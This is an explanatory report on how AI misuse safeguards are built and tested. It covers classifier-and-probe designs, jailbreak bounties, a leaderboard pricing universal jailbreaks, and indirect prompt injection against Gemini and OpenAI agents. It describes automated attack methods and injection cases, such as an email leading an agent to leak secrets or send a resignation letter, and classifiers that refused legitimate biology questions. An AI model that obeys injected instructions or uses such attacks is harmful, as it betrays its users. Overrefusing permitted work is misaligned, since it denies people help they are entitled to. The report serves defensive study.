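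To reduce the compute needed, the researchers ran the checks in stages. A classifier that uses little compute checks all the traffic and passes about 10% of it to one that uses much more. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flag at this stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

In the final system the first stage is no longer a separate model. As Claude processes text, its layers produce large sets of numbers, called activations, which it normally discards. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up, giving a score at each token t of

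zₜ = w · ψₜ + b,

where ψₜ stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant. This takes almost no extra computing. During training the researchers average the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm.

Some conversations begin innocently and turn harmful later, but each training example has only one label for the whole conversation. Anthropic's researchers therefore weight each position during training in proportion to the exponential of its averaged score. The positions that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful then count most, and the probe is penalized very little for treating an innocent opening as innocent.

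The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times an exchange classifier's score. The combination works better than either part alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems through bounty programmes with eight questions each. In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five questions. A universal jailbreak is an attack that did this for all eight.

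| System | Testers' queries | Serious flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computing power, using about 1% as much as Claude Opus 4 itself, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

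The gain in security is less certain, because the counts are small. If the final system were as weak as the separate filters, and testers found flaws at random, they would still find at most one serious flaw in 198,000 queries about 12% of the time. The bounty rules, some of the questions and the Claude model behind the classifiers also changed between versions. The two-stage system's count of zero covers only the bounty programme. Expert testers outside it found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

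Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But in the researchers' own comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the drop was about a third. Both intermediate systems in that comparison refused less than the final one.

### Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's assessments found that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, reported at the launch that Anthropic no longer considered its existing bioweapons safeguards sufficient because it was now concerned about "well-resourced malicious actors". The May 2025 standard had concerned help for people with a basic scientific education.

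Anthropic responded by blocking almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answered these questions instead, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes. Anthropic said that over 95% of all sessions were unaffected, but for anyone working in biology, the launch version resembled the 2025 prototype in being secure but refusing much legitimate work. Anthropic defends the decision by saying that perfecting the classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

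On 7 August Anthropic announced a revised classifier. Its staff had rewritten the constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology questions were passed to the weaker model. Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework now reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not, so professional researchers need another route. Anthropic has since opened one for vetted organisations, which can use its Mythos models through verification programmes, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains.

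The 85% fall could mean either that the classifier now separates harmless from dangerous questions better or that it lets more of everything through. Anthropic checked that it would still "generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but published no figure for the harmful requests it misses. No reported attack on the biology safeguards prompted the revision. Fable 5's separate cybersecurity classifier, however, did need a repair because of a reported attack, within weeks of the launch.

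### Whether a repair stops more than one attack

Refusals and costs drove many of the changes since 2025:

| Version | Problem that came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Refused 44% of traffic | More permitted categories, new thresholds, smaller models |
| Challenge version, February 2025 | A universal jailbreak | Other safeguards around the classifiers in production |
| Separate filters | Split requests and disguised answers | Exchange classifier |
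| Exchange classifier | 50% higher computing cost | Two-stage classifiers |
| Two-stage classifiers | Still costly; experts found universal jailbreaks | Internal probe |
| Fable 5's biology classifier, June 2026 | Blocked nearly all biology questions | Rewritten constitution and retraining |

When an attack gets through, the quickest repair is to retrain the classifier on it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with only one successful attack from each of six types of jailbreak. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations of each attack, aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers retrained an input filter on these together with harmless requests.

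The attack success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same types and by 93.6% for variants unlike those in the training set, with little change in refusals. The average success rate across both sets was about 1.3% with the imitations, but 12% when repeated copies of the original examples replaced them. Another method, which had a language model write text patterns for blocking attacks, did well against the original types but noticeably worse against the variants.

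So a repair can also work against similar attacks. But the researchers chose the variants in advance, typically by switching to another code or adding an instruction. Nobody studied the retrained filter and then tried to beat it, and Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the technique may be able to exploit it. Rapid response also depends on the company noticing the attack quickly and on the first few failures doing little harm.

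Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute broke successive versions of its misuse classifiers, before and after release. Anthropic patched some flaws individually, including one that let attackers mislead the classifiers with false annotations. In response to a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges, it rebuilt the architecture to address that whole class of attacks. Anthropic estimates that adjusting a classifier can often take 1 to 10 days, while a new design takes weeks or months.

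The testers also built software that refined a weak jailbreak step by step into an effective universal one. That is a bad sign for narrow patches, because an attack that a patch has only weakened can become the starting point for a stronger one.

Disguised answers have been especially hard to prevent. Sharma and colleagues had trained the original input filter to catch requests for coded replies, but word substitution still helped people get through the public challenge and appeared again in the tests that led to the exchange classifier. Changing what the classifier could see then roughly halved the rate of serious flaws, though one tester still found a universal jailbreak after 100 hours. This evidence suggests that retraining works well against a known attack and its close variants, while redesign stops more attacks of the same kind, but not all of them.

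The time a successful attack takes has not risen steadily. The four universal jailbreaks against the separate filters took an average of 27 hours by the testers' own estimates. Serious flaws in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the final system took 30. However, these figures leave out testers who failed. Testers spent a total of about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious flaw, so most of the difficulty may be in finding a flaw at all.

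### Objections to the tests

The developer decides what counts as breaking its own safeguard. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the first bounty asked only for universal jailbreaks, since an attack that worked on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. By that measure the prototype had gaps, since nine reports contained answers to more than six questions.

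Sharma and colleagues reply that making such a weapon takes many steps, and that a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In their example, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step would get through ten steps only 0.6% of the time, if every step required one. But the calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. A real attacker could retry, combine jailbreaks or look up the missing step elsewhere, and someone with training might need help with only one or two. The later research partly addresses Willison's objection by counting attacks that answer six or seven of the eight questions.

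Government testing is Anthropic's best answer to the criticism that it evaluates its own safeguards. Anthropic gave the testers models without safeguards, design documents and the classifiers' scores, far more than bug bounty participants get. But the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic's account of it includes no success rates. The AI Security Institute also aims to help developers strengthen their systems, so its role is closer to a collaborator's than an examiner's.

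Money and time limits affect who takes part and what they find. Anthropic calculates that a skilled tester who needs 50 hours for a top-quality universal jailbreak earns $520 an hour from the $26,000 bounty. But most testers find nothing. The prototype's programme paid $95,000 for about 4,720 hours of work, or roughly $20 an hour, and the public challenge paid about $15 an hour. Those rates may attract enthusiasts, but testing at those rates reveals little about what a well-funded group could do with salaried experts. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards might have produced stronger attacks, and the maximum later rose to $35,000. The deadline also affected the public challenge's result, because Anthropic would have reported that nobody passed all eight levels if the challenge had lasted five days instead of seven.

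Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible" for any model. The company says it aims to make jailbreaks expensive to develop and to find the major ones before malicious users do.

Even classifiers that scored perfectly on these tests would leave other harms uncovered. The 2025 classifiers covered selected routes to CBRN weapons, and Anthropic acknowledged that protection was weaker against other routes and against attackers who need only a little guidance. It considered those threats less likely but said it was uncertain. Fable 5's classifiers also cover cybersecurity and distillation (copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers), according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. For other harms, Anthropic relies on Claude's refusal training and later monitoring. Adding a topic is technically easy because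 it begins with new rules in a constitution, but each new topic brings more false positives, and Fable 5's first two months showed how many Anthropic was willing to accept for biology.

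## Measuring safeguards by what it costs to break them

Even if nobody can build a model that resists every jailbreak, a developer can make jailbreaks harder to find, and testers can try to measure how much effort finding one takes. Anthropic's bounty programmes gave rough estimates for Claude, but other companies did not run the same test. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research centre GovAI, notes that the field has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, adds that testers use different and often unstated sets of attacks, which makes their results hard to reproduce.

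In July 2026, FAR.AI published an attempt at a common test. It ran the same attacks on four companies' leading models and estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each.

### How the leaderboard works

FAR.AI started with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves. The other 44 add pressure, disguise the text or press the model for more after its first answer. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that almost none succeeds on its own. Software therefore combines them, and there are more than 100 million valid combinations. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 designed by an experienced red-teamer.

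The full test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half state their harmful purpose openly. The rest are technical questions that FAR.AI wrote to have little or no legitimate use, with outside experts reviewing them. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers narrowed the field in three stages:

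1. They tried each combination on 8 requests per domain and kept it for that domain if at least 4 succeeded.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half.
3. They tried the rest on all 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

Automatic graders counted an answer as a success only if it complied, addressed the request and contained at least half the harmful details on a checklist. Many academic studies have checked only whether the answer opens with agreement. Gleave considers that method badly broken because OpenAI now trains its models to respond helpfully while leaving out the dangerous part.

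FAR.AI compared its graders with human judgements of 600 answers. The graders counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the leaderboard probably undercounts jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly across requests, a technique that worked on 90% of them would score about 69% and would not count as universal.

### Results and the effect of expertise

The table counts a jailbreak once if it was universal in at least one domain. The cost is what FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

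| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

For Grok 4.5, $58 is the average price of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates this result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. None of the combinations was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

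Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro either. Gleave says this is because companies began with biology, safeguards take about a year to prepare, and dangerous biology questions are easier to separate from harmless ones. Ten of the expert combinations were universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but none were for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, though, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

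Expertise made a large difference for the two weaker models. Universal jailbreaks made up 6.3% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert ones for Grok 4.5, and 1.8% and 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the expert rates, an attacker with the red-teamer's knowledge would usually find one within two tries. The expert combinations also worked across several domains more often. But success rates for the two sets had a correlation of 0.93 across models and domains, so the expert combinations mostly exploited the same weak points as the random ones.

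A separate test by the security company F5 supports the top and bottom of the ranking. In August 2026, F5's security leaderboard had Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, according to the company's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026).

### From a count to a price

An average price per jailbreak is a little artificial, because an attacker may need only one. FAR.AI therefore made a second estimate, for an imaginary attacker who takes combinations in random order, screens each on 8 requests and tests the survivors on 103. That larger number is enough to tell a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is

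cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R.

c is the price of one query and s is the average chance that a combination survives the screen, so the bracket gives the expected number of queries per combination. N is the number of combinations tested and W is the number expected to pass both steps, so N / W is how many the attacker tries before finding one that works. R corrects for near-duplicates. If ten working jailbreaks are all variants of one idea, the attacker still has to find that idea, so R raises the total cost.

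By this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and excluding biology. Without the screen, the attacker would pay $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The models stayed in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried, but the order of the domains changed. Cyber was Grok 4.5's cheapest domain to break by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of the four for the imaginary attacker, at $206. The leaderboard therefore supports the claim that Grok 4.5 is easier to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro much better than it supports any particular dollar figure. The prices also exclude labour and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

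### What follows from finding nothing

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could only calculate a lower bound on the cost of finding one. If 0.3% of combinations were universal jailbreaks for one of these models, 1,000 random draws would have about a 5% chance of missing them all. Finding none therefore gives 95% confidence that at most about 3 in 1,000 combinations work. An attacker drawing from the same pool should expect to try at least about 330 combinations before finding one, which FAR.AI estimates would cost $14,200.

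This is a bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker would spend less. Even if only 3 combinations in 1,000 worked, one attacker in ten would find a universal jailbreak within 35 tries.

The $14,200 figure is also rough, because FAR.AI gives it both for an attacker who screens combinations on 8 requests and for one who runs all 103 every time. By FAR.AI's own formula, the first attacker should pay far less if most combinations fail the screen, so the bound for that attacker may be several times too high. The zeros are also somewhat uncertain. The 600 answers that people checked included no successful attack on a Claude or GPT model, so nobody knows how often the graders would miss one.

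The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks in this test. The test can separate weak safeguards from strong ones but cannot show whether the strong ones are still improving.

### Stronger attacks on the models that held

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. These attacks broke the twelve published defences in 2025, so even a safeguard with a high price on the leaderboard might cost a capable attacker less to break.

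OpenAI spent much more than FAR.AI looking for weaknesses in its own model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks. Even at a dollar per GPU-hour, that search would cost about fifty times FAR.AI's lower bound. Outside testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's account of the system card. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI reported.

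FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol after its release, so the repairs may have made the released version harder to break than the versions AISI attacked. But AISI succeeded in every round, so another round would probably have succeeded too. Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier had also needed a repair.

AISI measures how hard safeguards are to break by how long its experts take to break them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system, using a publicly known weakness. For the second, they needed over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and had to develop a new attack. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the answers these jailbreaks produced were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without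 safeguards.

The time needed to break a model's safeguards varies greatly between companies and between types of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a red-teamer says it takes about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and five hours for others'. Gleave thinks a determined expert would now need weeks to break the best-defended models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

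Measuring a safeguard by the hours an expert needs to break it accounts for skill, which FAR.AI's random search leaves out, but that number can fall even when the safeguard has not changed. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has built such a tool, the next jailbreak may take much less human time.

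### Repeated attempts

Both measures assume that the attacker wants a technique that works reliably. Someone who needs a single answer can simply keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Gray Swan, a testing company that collects attacks through public contests, publishes values of p for 54 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The values are based on single-turn and multi-turn attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The table shows the formula applied to Gray Swan's results for three models tested in November 2026.

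| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

A single attempt to break the chemical weapons safeguards is four times as likely to succeed on Gemini 4 Neon as on GPT-6.2 Astra, but after 50 attempts the difference is less than twofold. These rates are consistent with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreaks in earlier models, since one successful attempt is not a universal jailbreak.

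Real attempts are not independent, however. Gray Swan's contest tracker lists 4,508 red-teamers who made 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of those attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent and succeeded at that rate, 94% of people who tried 100 times would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever broke a model. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, but the successful ones averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that they were more skilled or had found a trick they could reuse.

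The formula overstates the defender's risk when some attackers succeed more often than others. Suppose half of all attackers succeed on 2.8% of attempts and the other half never succeed. The average is still 1.4%, but the chance that a randomly chosen attacker succeeds within 50 attempts is 38%, not the 51% the formula gives.

Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. People learn from failed attempts, so later ones may be more likely to succeed, and anyone who finds a working attack can share it. A company can limit the number of attempts by closing accounts that keep setting off its classifiers, but Gleave considers such bans weak because resellers supply new accounts cheaply. He suggests a minimum deposit, which would make each new account cost money without requiring users to identify themselves.

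### Attackers can choose the weakest model

If one model refuses to help, a person can try another. When several models could give the same help, that person only needs to break the cheapest one to break, so spending more on safeguards for the model that is hardest to break would not raise the price of getting that help. This is FAR.AI's main warning, because the prices on its leaderboard differ by more than a hundredfold.

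The argument is weaker where the models differ in ability. Safeguards on the most capable model still deny attackers help that no other model can give, which is the uplift that matters most. Claude Fable 5 ranked first for both capability and security in F5's test, but the most capable model can't be relied on to be the most secure. AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. In AISI's view, robustness depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into defences.

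The advantage of guarding the best model is also temporary. AISI points out that the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so less guarded models will eventually be able to do the same things. Until then, strong safeguards on today's leading models give governments and potential targets time to prepare. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer".

### A shared minimum

FAR.AI wants to make the models with the weakest safeguards harder to break by introducing a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak built from the listed techniques reliably gets usable help in the five domains. FAR.AI argues that every developer can do this, because several already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. It suggests that governments could buy only models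 that meet the standard.

Failing the standard shows that cheap, familiar attacks work against a model. Passing is much less informative, and FAR.AI says that it does not certify a model as secure. A pass may also become less informative over time. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its report so that they could fix the weaknesses, and a developer could train a model on the attacks in the report without making it much safer against others. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change and to consider adaptive attacks in later versions.

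The test also covers only conversations whose follow-up messages are fixed in advance, regardless of what the model says. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) found that success rates for single-message attacks poorly predict those for longer attacks. The two rates differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and for some models the difference was in the opposite direction.

More importantly, the leaderboard does not measure false positives, so a model that refused every request would get the best possible score. When FAR.AI sent its harmful requests without any jailbreak, Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked all of them before the model began to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards did the same for most biology and cyber requests, but for fewer than 20% in each of the other domains, where the model itself usually had to refuse. The two models have the same score, but people with legitimate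 questions may find them very different to use. For example, Fable 5 once passed Gleave's question about how sake is fermented to a weaker model.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index accounts for false positives by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, though it gives more weight to refusals (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so it reveals little about how models handle borderline work in virology or computer security, where false positives do most damage. One of its five evaluations uses common adversarial techniques, but the index doesn't estimate what a determined attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards.

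### Whether defenders are gaining

The best evidence of progress comes from biology. AISI found that breaking the second system took forty times as much expert time as breaking the first, and required a new attack, while a known one had worked on the first. But AISI compared only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended domains, and does not say that the same company made both. Grok 4.5 fits the same pattern, since it improved in biology but not elsewhere.

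Gleave worked on adversarial attacks for a decade and spent much of that time arguing that the attacker had the advantage. He now thinks the defender has it, at least when an attacker wants detailed help over a long conversation. An attack on an image classifier needs only a tiny change to the picture, but an attacker who wants help with a weapon has to make the model understand the harmful goal and pursue it for thousands of tokens without a monitor detecting it. Gleave finds that even a jailbroken model tends to reveal its next steps in its written reasoning, which makes that reasoning a good thing to monitor.

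That argument is plausible for biology but weaker for cyberattacks. Writing malicious code closely resembles ordinary programming, so a company can't block every request that looks like it without losing customers who use the model to write software. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and accepts that they hinder some harmless users. AISI's success in every round before launch was also in cyber.

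A rising price is also not enough to deter attackers if the value of a jailbreak rises faster. More capable models can do more for an attacker, and Gleave compares jailbreaks for the best-defended ones to zero-days, the undisclosed software flaws that attackers hoard because nobody has patched them. A price of $14,000 would hardly deter a group that wants a weapon, and the group could use a universal jailbreak many times before the company found and fixed the flaw. The cost per use therefore depends on how long a jailbreak keeps working, which neither FAR.AI's figures in dollars nor AISI's in hours measure.

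## AI agents and prompt injection

Someone who finds a jailbreak has to use the model to benefit from it, so the AI company can watch and close their account. Prompt injection takes away that advantage, because the attacker may have no account with the company. The victim's AI agent reads the attacker's hidden instructions and does the damage through the victim's account.

Agents also read far more outside text than any team of testers could imitate by hand. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have therefore built software that attacks their own agents, and they use the successful attacks as training data. Their results are some of the best evidence of how much protection a fast cycle of attack and repair can provide.

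### How an email can redirect an assistant

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant to summarise her unread email. One message is a bakery's newsletter. Under the opening hours, the bakery has added a sentence asking any AI assistant to put "buy a cake" in the reader's calendar. The assistant then does the following:

1. It calls a mail tool, which returns the text of the unread messages.
2. It adds that text to the model's context, which already holds Ana's request.
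3. The model chooses its next action from everything in the context, and takes the bakery's sentence for part of its task.
4. It calls the calendar tool, adds the entry and then writes the summary.

The mail and calendar tools both worked correctly, but a mistake in step 3 left Ana with a calendar entry she never asked for. As Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, current models do not perfectly distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data. Refusal training helps little here because a calendar entry is harmless, and forwarding an email usually is too, unless an attacker has chosen the recipient.

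### Google DeepMind's automated attackers

Google DeepMind has run attacks on successive versions of its Gemini models since early 2024. Its staff found the first successful injections by hand, but new models arrived too quickly for manual testing. Automated attacks now run continuously against past, current and future versions, though the company gives no fixed schedule.

In the main tests, a fictional user has mentioned a passport number, a social security number or a password reset token earlier in a conversation. The attacker controls one email or calendar invitation and tries to make Gemini send out the secret. The attacker does not know what the conversation contains, so the same text has to work on hundreds of conversations that the attacker did not use to design it.

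Three programs search for such texts. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes an injection and another suggests improvements, guided by how likely Gemini is to follow it. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that raise that likelihood. TAP uses only Gemini's replies and develops the most promising attempts. In every scenario, at least one of the three succeeded on over 70% of test conversations when Gemini 2.0 had no defences, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to develop.

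A fourth program rewrote the successful attacks into thousands of varied training examples. To get a correct response for each example, the researchers ran the model again with a warning not to reveal private information, and kept the responses in which the attack failed. A classifier then removed any that still followed the injected instructions. Training on these examples, together with reinforcement learning, taught Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions and finish the user's task, with no noticeable loss of general ability.

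The table shows each program's best success rate against each model, with no safeguards outside the model. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

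This is a fall of 47 percentage points, from a mean of 89% to 42%, which Shi and colleagues describe as an average reduction of about 47%. Some of the protection carried over to the calendar tool, but TAP still succeeded there almost every time.

Gemini 2.5 had looked much more robust in an earlier static test, which used 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the adaptive attacks.

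Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the warning alone had cut it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so here a sentence in the prompt did more than the training. The warning is also crude, because users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning is too closely suited to their simple tests and might fail against more complex attacks.

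The best later evidence on Gemini comes from outside Google. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,679 successful attacks from a public contest and reran them on 15 models. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The improvement is clear, but this was another static test, and it slightly favours the newer model because contestants had developed some of the attacks against the older one.

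### OpenAI's attackers, from Atlas to GPT-Red

ChatGPT Atlas was a web browser with an agent that could read pages, click and type for its user. In December 2025 OpenAI sent all Atlas users a retrained agent, after an automated attacker discovered a new class of injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the process behind the update:

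1. A language model trained by reinforcement learning proposes an injection.
2. A simulator works out how the Atlas agent would respond, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model revises the injection and tries again, several times, before settling on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new agent, concentrating on the attacks that currently succeed, and uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

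OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the record of the agent's reasoning. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders could not tell how much it had helped. The company conceded that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advised users to keep the agent logged out of sites it did not need and to avoid broad instructions. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) reported doubts about whether agents could ever work safely across the open web.

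OpenAI closed Atlas in August 2026 and moved its agent into the ChatGPT desktop app, a plan that Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*. By then the company had a stronger attacker, GPT-Red. In training, GPT-Red earns rewards for successful attacks, while varied defending models earn rewards for resisting them and completing their original tasks. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, call this the largest documented safety training run. Two of the researchers, Christopher Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr, had also worked on the Gemini programme.

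OpenAI does not release GPT-Red but uses its attacks to train the models it does release. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company has used GPT-Red or a forerunner in training every production model since GPT-5.3. One early find was a class of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. Their success rate reached at least 95% on GPT-5.1 but was below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of "direct" injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections. OpenAI found no loss of ability and no increase in needless refusals.

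The 0.05% figure is impressive but narrow. GPT-Red had finished training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, so the test used an attacker the model had already trained against. Yin and colleagues broke MetaSecAlign by training a new attacker against it, but OpenAI's announcement reports no such test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement also doesn't define "direct". Shi and colleagues use the word for text that the user types, which would exclude the bakery's newsletter.

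Indirect injections arrive in material that the agent retrieves. In July, OpenAI reported only that its latest model scored above 97% against them on several benchmarks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives a newer model's October scores as 99.99% on direct injections and 97.13% on indirect ones. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, about one indirect attack in 35 still worked.

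GPT-Red has also succeeded outside simulations. OpenAI set it against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that spread like a computer worm, because agents copied them into their own emails and files. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw this only in simulation and plans to train future models against it. The company had hoped automation would let it fix weaknesses before any known attack. The discovery also means that months of intensive search had not already found every kind of attack.

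### What public contests add

Contests let outsiders attack several companies' agents under the same rules. Dziemian and colleagues describe one with $40,000 in prizes that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Contestants wrote one piece of text that an agent would read while working. In most scenarios, the text had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. For example, an assistant asked to check for urgent email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

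The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded against all 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers often can't do. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning turned off. Successes on each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so contestants kept finding attacks that worked while the models stayed fixed.

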